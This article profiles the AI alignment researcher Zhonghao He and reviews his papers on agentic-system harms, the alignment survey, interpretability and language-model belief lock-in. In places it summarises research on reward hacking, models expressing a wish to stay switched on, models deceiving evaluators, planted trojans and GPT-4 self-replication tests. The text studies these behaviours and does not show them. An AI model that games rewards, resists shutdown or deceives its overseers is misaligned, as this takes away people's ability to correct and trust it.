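# Zhonghao He: career and research in AI alignment

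## From Shantou to Cambridge: education and entry into AI alignment, 2014–2023

Zhonghao He (何忠豪, family name He) is an early-career researcher in AI alignment. He studied at the University of Cambridge, co-wrote a large survey of the field led from Peking University, and now works mainly on how language models affect what people believe. A 2026 paper lists his affiliation as the University of Oxford. In 2025, he wrote on his homepage that his main interest was designing machines that help people learn, think and deliberate. His page in a computer science bibliography, *Zhonghao He*, lists at least eight papers from 2023 to 2026.

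AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. It is needed because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They choose an objective and training data, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well on the objective, sometimes in ways nobody wanted. Much alignment research now deals with language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT. Interpretability is research into what happens inside an AI model and how that produces its behaviour. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called for more of it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), in response to the "black-box" nature of current models.

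Before he published any technical research, He worked in AI governance and field-building. AI governance concerns the laws, institutions and international agreements that might steer the technology. Field-building means recruiting and training people to work on AI's risks. Information about his education and early posts comes mostly from his own website and CVs, which agree on the outline but differ on some details.

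### Shantou, two start-ups and a summer at Stanford

Zhonghao He studied for a bachelor's degree at Shantou University, in southern China, from August 2014 to June 2019, according to the CV page of his website. His subject is listed there as English and Global Studies, and in a 2025 CV as English and Linguistics. The relevant coursework listed in both includes machine learning, mathematics and linguistics.

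As an undergraduate, he co-founded Homeal, which he describes as a sharing-economy app about food and culture. In February 2017 the project received a start-up grant from Cyberport, a technology hub owned by the Hong Kong government. In a CV, He (2024) lists the award as "$100,000" without naming the currency. The amount was probably in Hong Kong dollars (about US$13,000), since grants from the same fund now total HK$100,000, paid in three stages. He was also chief operating officer of another venture, Charity Box, but gives no dates for this role.

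In the summer of 2019 he attended a session in cognitive science and philosophy at Stanford University, with courses in the mathematical foundations of computing, minds and machines, and neuroscience. The website gives the dates as June to September, while the 2025 CV gives May to August. His CVs then list nothing dated until June 2021.

### Governance and field-building, 2021–2022

The earliest dated AI work in the record is on governance. From June 2021 to February 2022, He held a fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university programme on threats that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. He writes that SERI chose him from over 300 applicants for a funded independent project. He studied the global governance of AI using the international relations concept of epistemic communities, which are networks of experts whose shared knowledge shapes policy.

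Fellows in a more recent round work full-time for ten weeks, with weekly advice from a mentor, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*. He adds that Stanford later featured his article on its website. The initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* page lists nine featured projects by title, without authors. One, "China's National-Team Approach to AI Policy Making", is close to his description, but nothing on the page connects it to him.

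From September 2021 to March 2022 he was also a research assistant at Columbia University, where he worked with Jenny Xiao, a doctoral candidate, on China, emerging technology and international cooperation. He prepared over 2,000 samples of publication data for a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group.

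In April 2022, He moved into field-building. As an organiser for SERI, he helped set up what he describes as its first programme focused on AI safety in China. With the funders Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, the organisers recruited seven China-based researchers with scientific or technical training. Four of them submitted a paper to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). He calls it a paper on "interoperability", probably a slip for interpretability, and does not say whether ICML accepted it.

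In October 2022 he became an affiliate of Concordia Consulting, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance. He lists among his projects there a Chinese version of a review of AI alignment, a submission to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, translations of technical safety research, and an article explaining an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. By his count, the article drew 3,000 reads on Chinese social media. He has a degree in English, and much of this work involved conveying ideas about AI risk between English and Chinese.

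### The master's degree and the turn to research

Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker with a programme on global catastrophic risks, supported several of these steps. Its largest documented contribution was a full scholarship, awarded in August 2022, for the Master of Studies in AI Ethics and Society at Cambridge. It had already worked with him on the programme for researchers in China. It may also have paid for his Stanford fellowship. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a grant record from May 2021, shows that Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for stipends in that programme a month before He began.

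He started the degree at Lucy Cavendish College in September 2022 and gives July 2025 as its end date. His coursework list is far more technical than the degree's title. It covers deep learning, reinforcement learning, probability, algorithms and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network. Several items carry Stanford course codes, so the list probably includes study outside the degree. *Zhonghao He*, a profile from the university's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), lists him as a master's student and a member of the centre's Early Career Community Committee.

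He began research within a few months of arriving. He dates a post at "Cambridge AI Safety Labs" from December 2022 and lists under it a paper written with David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge. The post appears to have been in Krueger's group, since he refers elsewhere in the 2024 CV to "David Krueger & Yaodong Yang's Labs". In the 2025 CV, he dates his work with Krueger and several other professors from December 2023, but the paper with Krueger came out in February 2023, so the earlier date fits better.

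He was still doing policy work in June and July 2023, as a research assistant at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. There he contributed to a document on a regulatory framework for advanced AI and wrote one-page briefings for the center's policy staff. He joined the Peking University survey the same summer.

None of these documents contains an account of why He took up AI alignment. On an older version of his homepage, he writes that his research interests "started with interpretability and AI alignment", and connects them with understanding machines and with cooperation between machines and people. The dated entries, however, begin with governance in 2021, followed by recruitment and translation in 2022 and alignment research from the end of that year.

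### The paper on agentic systems

He's first alignment paper was *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023), which tried to anticipate what could go wrong as AI systems came to act with less and less human direction. Chan, Salganik and colleagues presented it in Chicago in June 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The title page lists 22 authors and marks He as one of eleven major contributors to the writing. The order of most of that group was randomised, so his place in the list doesn't indicate how much he contributed. By his own account, he took part at every stage, from brainstorming to final editing, and wrote or helped to write sections 2, 3 and 4. Those sections, which make up most of the paper, define agency, argue that the harms need anticipating, and describe them.

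Chan and colleagues named four characteristics and proposed that a system has more agency the more of them it shows, particularly in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without being told concretely how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human intervening. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning covers decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, and predictions over a long horizon.

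Their example was a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, chooses and reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would search the internet by itself. The user would no longer choose, or even be able to choose, which papers were relevant.

The scheme ranks systems only roughly. Chan and colleagues gave no scale for any of the four characteristics and no rule for weighing them against each other, and they left metrics for agency to future work. One of their own examples also fits the scheme badly. They wrote that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because the robots stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. But a robot that works without human intervention would seem to rank high on directness of impact, so if agency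 comes in degrees, the robot should have at least a little.

Chan and colleagues distinguished agency from responsibility in response to the objection that calling software an agent absolves its makers. They borrowed from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies what happens when one party delegates a task to another with different incentives and information. Just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm, companies and developers can be held responsible for the systems they deploy. They kept the word to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They did not claim that machines are conscious or have moral agency.

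Chan and colleagues expected AI systems to become more agentic, partly for commercial reasons. A system that needs less human intervention is cheaper to run, and one that is free to choose its own method may find a better one than its designers would have. They also pointed to military competition, scientific prestige and weak regulation, and to the possibility that agency would emerge from general improvements in capability without anyone designing it in. They conceded that researchers had been too optimistic about AI before, and that language models in early 2023 planned poorly. They therefore predicted only that training larger models on more data would probably yield appreciably more agentic systems, even without a technical breakthrough. They answered the objection that unreliable systems would stay out of use by arguing that hype and investment had repeatedly pushed faulty systems into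 deployment.

Some of the harms they foresaw are slow and spread across society. Each decision by such a system may look trivial while the total does lasting damage, and they cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm had contributed to higher housing costs across the United States. They worried especially about training recommender systems, which select what people see on social media, to maximise engagement over long periods. A system trained this way has an incentive to change its users' preferences and beliefs, because doing so may make them easier to keep engaged. He's later research is about a related danger in language models.

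Another group of harms concerns power. Organisations, each for its own good reasons, might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody could understand why the systems governed as they did. Citizens must be able to understand the reasons for decisions to govern themselves collectively, and explaining one decision does not explain a system's long-term plan. Power might also become concentrated among the companies and engineers who own the systems, because the surest way to make a system more agentic was to spend more on computing and data, which favoured large firms. The paper presents both outcomes as possible but not inevitable.

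Chan and colleagues also allowed for harms that nobody had yet identified, and gave two possible sources. One is reward hacking, in which a system exploits the measure of success instead of doing the intended task. For example, an AI trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners left the course and circled indefinitely, earning a high score without finishing the race. The other is instrumental goals, such as money or influence, which are useful for almost any purpose. They cited an experiment which found that more reinforcement learning, or training through rewards, could make a language model more likely to express a desire for wealth or for staying switched on. They warned against reading too much into this, since expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

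The paper reports no experiments, so its forecasts are only as reliable as the research it draws on and its reasoning about incentives. It tentatively suggests several remedies, including trials and simulations before deployment, limits on computing power, and a threshold of agency above which a system could not be used in areas such as health care, finance or the military.

He states in his CVs, correctly, that the GPT-4 technical report cites the paper. OpenAI published the report in March 2023, a month after the paper appeared. The paper is one of 105 references in the system card, the report's safety section, and is cited in a passage on risky behaviours that may emerge in more powerful models. OpenAI's explanation of "agentic" closely follows three of the paper's four characteristics and leaves out directness of impact. OpenAI also cites the paper, with two other works, for the statement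 that some evidence of such behaviour already exists, which is generous because the paper contains no experiments. The same passage describes preliminary tests in which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources on their own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how software developers supervise the AI agents they use in their daily work, also cites the paper.

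## The Peking University survey and the work on interpretability, 2023–2024

He spent a few months of 2023 working with a research group at Peking University that was writing a long survey of AI alignment. His website gives the dates as July to October, while his CVs give August to November and place the work in both Beijing and Cambridge. By his account, he wrote the survey's overview of interpretability. The preprint and the journal record both list him at Cambridge, where he was taking his master's degree, so his tie to Peking University was a short research post and not a formal affiliation.

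Yaodong Yang, the survey's corresponding author, leads Peking University's alignment research team, PKU Alignment. The team's results listed in the university's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* include BeaverTails, a dataset for training models to avoid harmful answers, and Safe RLHF, a training method with the same purpose. Yang's page in a database of language research, *Yaodong Yang*, includes a 2026 paper on language models' bias towards the values of rich Western countries.

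Jiaming Ji, the first author, was one of Yang's doctoral students. In early 2024, Ji described himself as a first-year student at the university's Institute for AI who had also helped fine-tune the models of Baichuan, a Chinese AI company. He is also the first author of "Language Models Resist Alignment", which he wrote with Yang, Tianyi Qiu and others.

Qiu, the survey's second author, later became He's closest collaborator. Qiu writes on his own profile that he co-led the writing of the survey and built ProgressGym, a framework for testing whether AI systems can follow moral progress. According to Foresight Institute's *Tianyi Alex Qiu*, he was a member of the Peking University team, then worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and became an AI safety fellow at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

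### How the survey divides up alignment

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is a survey of the whole field, intended to be accessible to beginners. Zhonghao He is the eighth of its 24 authors. The survey has about 60 pages of main text and cites the paper on agentic systems that he had worked on a few months earlier.

Ji and colleagues described an aligned system by four properties, which they called RICE: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They did this because alignment had no agreed definition. "Human intentions" might be those of one person or of humanity, and an intention might be a direct order, the wish behind it or a preference shown only in behaviour.

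Robustness means a system works reliably in unfamiliar situations and under attack, and keeps the right objective as well as its skills. A robust language model would keep refusing harmful requests even when a user tried a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its training. Interpretability means people can understand the system's reasoning. Controllability means people can direct and correct the system, and it does not resist shutdown or a change of objective. Ethicality means it respects human norms and values. Ji and colleagues present the four as intermediate aims that serve alignment. They can conflict, since a system that obeyed every order would be perfectly controllable but would act unethically whenever it was ordered to.

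The survey's other main idea is the alignment cycle, which has two phases. In forward alignment, developers train a system to meet a set of requirements, such as which kinds of robustness they want and how to measure them. Backward alignment covers everything done to check and govern the result, and its findings lead to revised requirements for the next round of training.

Forward alignment has two parts, learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. The first includes methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare alternative answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Learning from feedback becomes difficult when a task is too complex for people to judge the answers. Learning under distribution shift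 means keeping a system aligned when its situation differs from training. In the game CoinRun, for example, agents often kept running to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin they were supposed to collect. They could still play the game well but had learned the wrong goal. Ji and colleagues also include under distribution shift systems that change their own inputs, such as a recommender system that shapes its users' preferences.

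Backward alignment consists of assurance and governance. Assurance means gathering evidence about whether a system is aligned, through safety tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and interpretability. Governance covers government rules, AI companies' internal policies, and outside audits. As part of backward alignment, Ji and colleagues call for risk assessments before, during and after training, and again once a system is in use.

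Many researchers instead divide the problem into "outer alignment", which means giving a system an objective that matches what its designers want, and "inner alignment", which means getting the system to adopt that objective. Ji and colleagues cite complaints that people mean different things by these terms and that the division creates unnecessary difficulties. Their two kinds of training correspond roughly to outer and inner alignment, while assurance and governance go beyond both. Their scheme is useful in practice because each part corresponds to work that somebody does at a particular stage. But repeating the cycle does not guarantee an aligned system. If a model can deceive its evaluators, their findings will lead to the wrong corrections in training.

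### The overview of interpretability

Ji and colleagues give this possibility of deception as one of the main reasons for interpretability research. Examining a model's internal workings might expose dishonesty that a behavioural test could miss. They also argue that the safety of a system whose workings are visible is, in principle, easier to guarantee than that of a black box.

The overview, about five pages long, sorts methods by when researchers apply them. Intrinsic interpretability means designing a model to be easier to understand, and post hoc interpretability means examining a model after training. Ji and colleagues considered several other classifications, such as sorting by the part of the network under study, and chose this one because it also fits AI systems that are not neural networks.

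Intrinsic methods have to deal with the many neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic replaced a standard component of a language model with one called SoLU, which made more neurons interpretable and preserved the model's performance. Other researchers have redesigned whole models to reason in small visible steps, which adds some complexity and reduces performance somewhat. A third approach, distillation, trains a simpler "student" model to imitate a complex one, though on intricate tasks the student may also be hard to interpret.

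The post hoc methods are more numerous. Circuit analysis looks for a small part of the network that performs a particular function. In the survey's largest example, researchers found the circuit that lets GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most other circuit analysis had dealt with toy models and toy tasks.

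In probing, researchers train a separate classifier to detect a concept in a model's internal activity, as Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did for space and time. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the network, either by disabling part of it (ablation) or by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from another run (patching). If the output changes, the part they altered plays a causal role. Ji and colleagues write that patching techniques help to detect deception.

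Attribution methods trace a model's behaviour to its sources. Some estimate how much each component contributed to an output, while others estimate which training examples were responsible by approximating how the model would differ had it been trained without them.

Probing and attribution to components both need a dataset that already contains the feature in question, which is their most serious weakness for safety. Researchers can use them to look only for kinds of misbehaviour that they have anticipated and collected examples of. Dictionary learning is more promising in this respect because it separates a model's features without labelled examples.

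The overview ends with three obstacles. The first is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features do not correspond to single neurons. This makes it hard to prove a model safe by listing everything it represents. Researchers might train models without superposition or disentangle the features afterwards, as dictionary learning does. The second is scale. A method that works on a toy model may be impractical on a large one, and a detailed account of small parts may still not explain behaviour such as planning or deception. The third is evaluation. Nobody knows a model's inner logic in advance, so researchers usually have no correct answer to check an explanation against, and different explanations sometimes contradict each other. One partial solution is to plant a hidden behaviour, called a trojan, in a model and test whether a method finds it.

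These obstacles have persisted since the survey. In September 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and non-profits reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). They reported progress but concluded that the methods still needed conceptual and practical improvements before many of the expected benefits could follow.

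### The journal version and the survey's reception

A shorter, 38-page version, "AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey", appeared in the journal ACM Computing Surveys, with a print date of April 2026. Jiaming Ji's page on the bibliography site dblp lists 29 authors for this version, the original 24 and five new ones, and He has moved from eighth place to tenth.

Other researchers have taken up the survey's vocabulary. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), a philosophical paper about goals such as self-preservation, lists RICE among several sets of alignment principles and presents forward and backward alignment as an alternative to inner and outer alignment. This is evidence that the terms are useful for describing the field, but not that following the principles makes AI systems safer.

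He makes the stronger claim in his CVs that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the alignment cycle. He doesn't say in which document or programme, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

### Multilevel interpretability

He's next project grew out of the obstacles he had described in his overview. He wanted to know whether neuroscience and cognitive science had tools that could help people understand artificial networks. According to his website, the project began in December 2023. In his Manifund funding proposal, *Mapping neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability*, he named four challenges. Superposition, scale and the lack of benchmarks came from the survey, and he added the inherent complexity of the systems.

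Zhonghao He asked for $600 a week for four to eight weeks on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects and discuss them in public. Two of the donors, Renan Araujo and Joel Becker, had already agreed to support him through their Aurora Scholarship, a small program for people who were Chinese nationals or had lived in China. They had invited nine people to apply, all recommended by a source they trusted. He received a total of $5,950 in donations for the project. His website dates the award to January 2023, probably by mistake, since the discussion on Manifund took place around the end of that year.

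In the proposal, He wrote that he probably lacked deep expertise in either field and that the comparison might turn out to be superficial. He planned to make up for this by talking to experts. One commenter on Manifund, Noa Nabeshima, had the same worry about such a short project but still thought it worth funding. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called it a cheap grant for a potentially useful paper. Nanda expected some neuroscience techniques to help his own work and many to be irrelevant, and he advised against spending effort on trying to publish in Nature, as He hoped to do.

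He had planned to release a preprint around Christmas, but it came out in August 2024. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) has 16 authors, with He as sole first author and Anna Ivanova and Grace Lindsay as senior authors. Adrian Weller, a Cambridge machine learning professor whom He names as a senior author in his CVs, is not among them. Gurnee, whose probing work the survey had cited, is a co-author.

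In the paper, He and colleagues mainly argue that no single kind of analysis can explain a complex neural system, whether biological or artificial. They borrow a framework from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what a system does and why. The algorithmic and representational level concerns the procedure it follows and the form in which it holds information. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

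Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register in his book *Vision* (1982). At the level of computation, it adds up prices. Addition suits this purpose partly because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. At the level of algorithm, the machine might store prices as decimal digits and add them from right to left, or it might use binary numbers. At the level of implementation, it might be made of metal wheels or electronic circuits. Two registers can therefore do the same job with different procedures, or follow the same procedure with different parts, and a complete map of the parts might not show what the machine is for.

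The same division applies to deception in a language model. At the level of computation, researchers can ask when a model misleads people and what purpose this serves. At the level of algorithm, they can ask whether the model represents the truth separately from what it tells the user, and how it gets from one to the other. At the level of implementation, they can ask which neurons and connections are responsible. An answer at one level does not settle the others. For example, a probe might find that a model represents a statement as false, but this would not explain why the model asserted it.

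He and colleagues match existing tools from both fields to the three levels and propose that researchers use them together. The framework helps to show which question a method addresses, and why two studies of the same behaviour may not compete. But the paper is a review and an argument without experiments, so it does not test the claim that matters most for safety, that researchers who work at all three levels would understand or predict a model better than those who concentrate on one.

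The comparison with the brain also has limits. Researchers can record every internal value in an artificial network and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with a living brain. Some techniques developed to cope with scarce data may therefore be of little use. He had foreseen part of this problem in his proposal to Manifund, warning that the two fields might correspond mainly in their concepts and algorithms, so a technique from one might not work directly in the other. He considered that a realistic outcome and not necessarily a failure.

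After the preprint came out, he reported on Manifund that he had presented the work at a New England workshop on mechanistic interpretability. He planned follow-up experiments and said he would need new funding for them. Two months later he started a project with Qiu on how language models influence people's beliefs and values. He gives January 2025 as the end of the interpretability work in his 2025 CV.

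## Prevail and the lock-in hypothesis, 2024–2025

In October 2024, Zhonghao He and Tianyi Qiu founded Prevail, a project to study and prevent lock-in caused by language models. Lock-in occurs when beliefs or values, possibly false ones, become hard to revise. The project shifted Zhonghao He's research from the inner workings of AI models to their effects on users. Max Kleiman-Weiner, a professor at the University of Washington, advised the project. In a CV, He (2025) lists a remote research engineer post at that university from October 2024 to June 2025, in which he co-led two papers with Kleiman-Weiner.

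Qiu was already worried about lock-in around the middle of 2024, when he wrote a funding proposal titled *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*. He argued that human values had improved greatly over the past millennium and that AI trained on today's values could stop this progress by surrounding people with like-minded machines. He thought this could happen even with the language models of the time, and that a permanent lock-in might be worse than extinction. By his count, fewer than three full-time AI safety researchers were working on the problem. The proposal raised no money, but in it Qiu said he was looking for long-term collaborators.

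On his website, He lists "value collapse" among the project's concerns and compares it to model collapse, the deterioration of AI models trained on other models' output. He thinks something similar could happen to human values as more public discussion passes through AI systems, and that the results would be more destructive.

### He's stated aims

On his homepage, He names two "Hamming problems", his phrase for the most important problems he can work on. One is whether feedback loops between people and language models will lead humanity into lock-in. The other is whether anyone can train truth-seeking AI once AI agents supply almost all the information people get. Truth-seeking AI is his term for AI that updates on evidence and helps people find the truth. His work on truth-seeking AI led to the Martingale Score, a test of how models revise their beliefs.

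Most developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, through RLHF. In January 2025 He began a second strand of Prevail to look for alternatives, with Andreea Bobu of MIT as adviser. He proposed making truth-seeking the training objective, using records of how people's opinions change as the reference data, and judging a model by how well people perform with its help. People also change their minds when they are misled, so the opinion records would need an independent check on whether the new opinion was better than the old one.

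His larger ambition is to build AI for human excellence ("arete" in Greek) and moral progress. He thinks this requires well-designed social institutions as well as tools that help individuals reason and act on their own judgement. He admits these concepts need a lot of work before anyone can put them into practice, and his published research deals with narrower questions.

Several small grants supported this work. He's CV lists awards from Lambda in 2024 and from the Foresight Institute and the Cosmos Institute in 2025. The Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* names only Qiu, for a project on training models to avoid belief lock-in, so the two probably shared that grant. Awards in that round ranged from $1,000 to $10,000.

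### The feedback loop

Prevail's main publication is *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) presented at ICML in Vancouver. Qiu and He contributed equally, and their co-authors were Tejasveer Chugh and Kleiman-Weiner.

The human-AI feedback loop begins when a language model learns people's beliefs from its training data. The model repeats those beliefs to its users, who tend to treat it as an impartial third party and become more confident in them. Their messages and ratings then go into the training data for the next version. The developers treat this data as independent evidence of what people think, although the previous version helped produce it. The next version therefore repeats the same beliefs with more apparent support, even if nobody intends this or says anything dishonest.

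Recommender systems on social media can create echo chambers too, but they mostly tailor their choices to each user. Developers train language models mainly on the combined preferences of all users, so these models might create one echo chamber for everybody. Qiu and colleagues doubt that personalised models would solve the problem, because each user could then end up in a separate loop.

### The formal model

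In the model, N agents estimate an unknown quantity, μ. One agent is the AI and the other N − 1 are people, who do not talk to each other. In every round, each person takes a new measurement of μ, which is correct on average but has random error. Each person also looks at the AI's current estimate, and the AI looks at everyone's.

Each agent holds a belief with some precision, a measure of confidence equal to the reciprocal of the variance. To update, a person averages their own measurements with the AI's estimate, weighting each by its precision. They first multiply the AI's precision by λ₂, their trust in the AI. The AI combines people's estimates in the same way, and λ₁ is the weight it gives each person. A trust of 1 leaves the other's stated precision unchanged, and a trust of 0 means ignoring the other's estimate.

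The AI's estimate already contains what people told it earlier, but they treat it as new information and so double-count the evidence. Each time a piece of evidence passes from the people to the AI and back, its total weight is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is greater than 1, the weight of old evidence grows faster than new measurements can accumulate, and the group locks in.

Suppose there are two people and one AI, so N − 1 = 2. Each measurement has a precision of 1, everybody starts with no information, and the AI only pools what people believe. The factor is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 if both kinds of trust are 0.5, and 2 if both are 1.

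| Round | Measurements taken by both people | Each person's precision, trust 0.5 | Each person's precision, trust 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.75 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 16.1 | 114 |
| 20 | 40 | 36.0 | 4,072 |

With the lower trust, no one is ever more confident than the available measurements justify. With full trust, after 20 rounds each person is as confident as if they had seen 4,072 measurements, though only 40 exist. A person's own 20 measurements make up about half a percent of the total weight, so new evidence hardly changes the estimate. The earliest measurements have gone around the loop most often, so if they were too high, the estimate stays too high.

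In numerical simulations, Qiu and colleagues found the expected change at the threshold. The group's estimate approached the truth when the factor was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a wrong value when it was 1.1. With 100 people, trust only has to exceed 0.1 in both directions for the group to lock in. The researchers add that people usually trust each member of a large group less, so having many users doesn't by itself make a chatbot certain to cause lock-in.

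The theorem as printed contains a slip. It states that a person's private estimate fails to reach the truth, but that estimate is an average of independent measurements and will reach the truth regardless. The proof concerns the combined estimate, which also includes what the AI reported and for which the claim makes sense.

A more important limit is that "false" here means only "not exactly right", so the error may be small. If 100 people take independent measurements, their first pooled estimate will usually be quite good, and the group may lock in very close to the truth. A serious error requires something more, such as a bias that most people share at the start. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that both could pull a group away from lock-in.

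### Simulations with language models

To see whether something similar happens with beliefs expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy played a person with an opinion on a question taken from r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. One question was whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. Another copy played an authority whose views came from the group. In each round, the members of the group consulted the authority and then updated their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust it.

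A larger model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four questions the agents converged near one end, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were around 0.9.

The instructions probably explain part of this. The agents had to state their belief in fewer than ten words, could not call the issue complex, and had to take an unambiguous stance. The authority had to choose one of the existing beliefs. These rules discourage intermediate positions and help a popular opinion spread. The agents also never received new evidence about the question, so the simulation shows a group converging but doesn't test whether it would resist correction, which is part of the definition of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues want to add such evidence in later simulations.

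### The ChatGPT data

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models. Their version had 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 that appeared to come from automated programs, identified by their repeated opening text.

They measured whether the ideas in users' messages became less diverse, because they could not observe lock-in directly. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and a clustering algorithm arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad groups at the top. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

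Their measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in this tree. For each pair, they find the smallest cluster that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the tree and S the number in that cluster, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log T.

The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, for example, it would be 0.5 if every pair shared a cluster of 1,000.

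Over the whole period, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model. More importantly, Qiu and colleagues tested whether the trend in diversity changed abruptly when the website switched to a new version of either model. They used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then compares their slopes at that date. Most other influences, such as a growing interest in politics, should change gradually and produce no kink.

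On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data, each time significantly (p < .05). Qiu and colleagues consider the evidence strong for two of the switches and ambiguous for the third, the last update of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For that update, four of the six combinations of measure and filter gave no significant result, and one of those four pointed towards greater diversity. The results table gives the direction and significance of each change but not its size.

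They also followed the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for the user's identity, the date, language, conversation length and several other factors. After each update, diversity was lower on all six measures, but the difference was significant on only two and close to significant on the main measure (p = .07). These effects are small. On the two significant measures, an update was associated with a drop of about 0.14 standard deviations of the within-user variation that the analysis left unexplained.

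### Whether a feedback loop caused the drop

The kink design rules out gradual changes, but a new version can also abruptly change who uses a website and what they use it for. People may come to try it, or move a type of task from one model to another. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users dividing tasks between models may partly explain the opposite trends in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their best check against a change in users is to follow the same people through the updates, but this covers only very active users and gives weaker results. It also doesn't fully control for tasks, because the same person may use a new version for different things.

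Even a real effect of the update might have a cause other than a feedback loop. A new version might refuse more requests or write longer answers, and users would then write different messages whether or not the version had learned anything from earlier users. The hypothesis depends on new versions learning from earlier users, which the study does not measure. A direct test would compare two versions that differ only in whether their training data included recent conversations.

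Lineage diversity is also an indirect measure of belief. It records which concepts come up, so two people arguing for and against abortion could get the same score. A population's opinions could become more uniform without changing the score. The score could also fall because people discuss fewer subjects, even if they disagree as much as before. Qiu and colleagues also wrote in the abstract of an earlier workshop version that signs of lower diversity in ChatGPT data had prompted the study. If those signs came from WildChat, that dataset cannot provide an independent test.

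They describe their results as early-stage evidence and write that they are not yet certain why diversity drops after an update. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots and outside researchers could run with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some participants. These cautions fit the evidence better than their claim elsewhere in the paper to have found the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs.

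Later research on chatbot use makes the alternative explanations more plausible. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months. Individual users' habits changed very little, while the user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. A trend in all users' combined messages can therefore appear even if hardly anyone changes their mind.

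Hicke and Tomlinson also examined a larger edition of WildChat and found that its users were far from typical, with highly proficient users overrepresented. Qiu and colleagues assume that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general. OpenAI may never have trained on these particular conversations, so their argument depends on the conversations being similar to the ones OpenAI did use. The tasks in WildChat also changed greatly. Between early 2023 and September 2024, requests to generate text rose from 22.8% to 55.3%, while simple factual questions fell by about half. Such a gradual shift would not produce a kink, but it could easily explain a long-term trend.

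In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 7,955 WildChat users from nearly the same period that the lock-in paper covered. Within a handful of sessions, people settled into a limited set of ways to phrase their requests, so habit alone can make a person's messages more uniform. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again, which is the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues found after updates. Both results can be true, because Zhu and colleagues looked mainly at wording, and at people who changed to a different model instead of receiving a new version of the same one.

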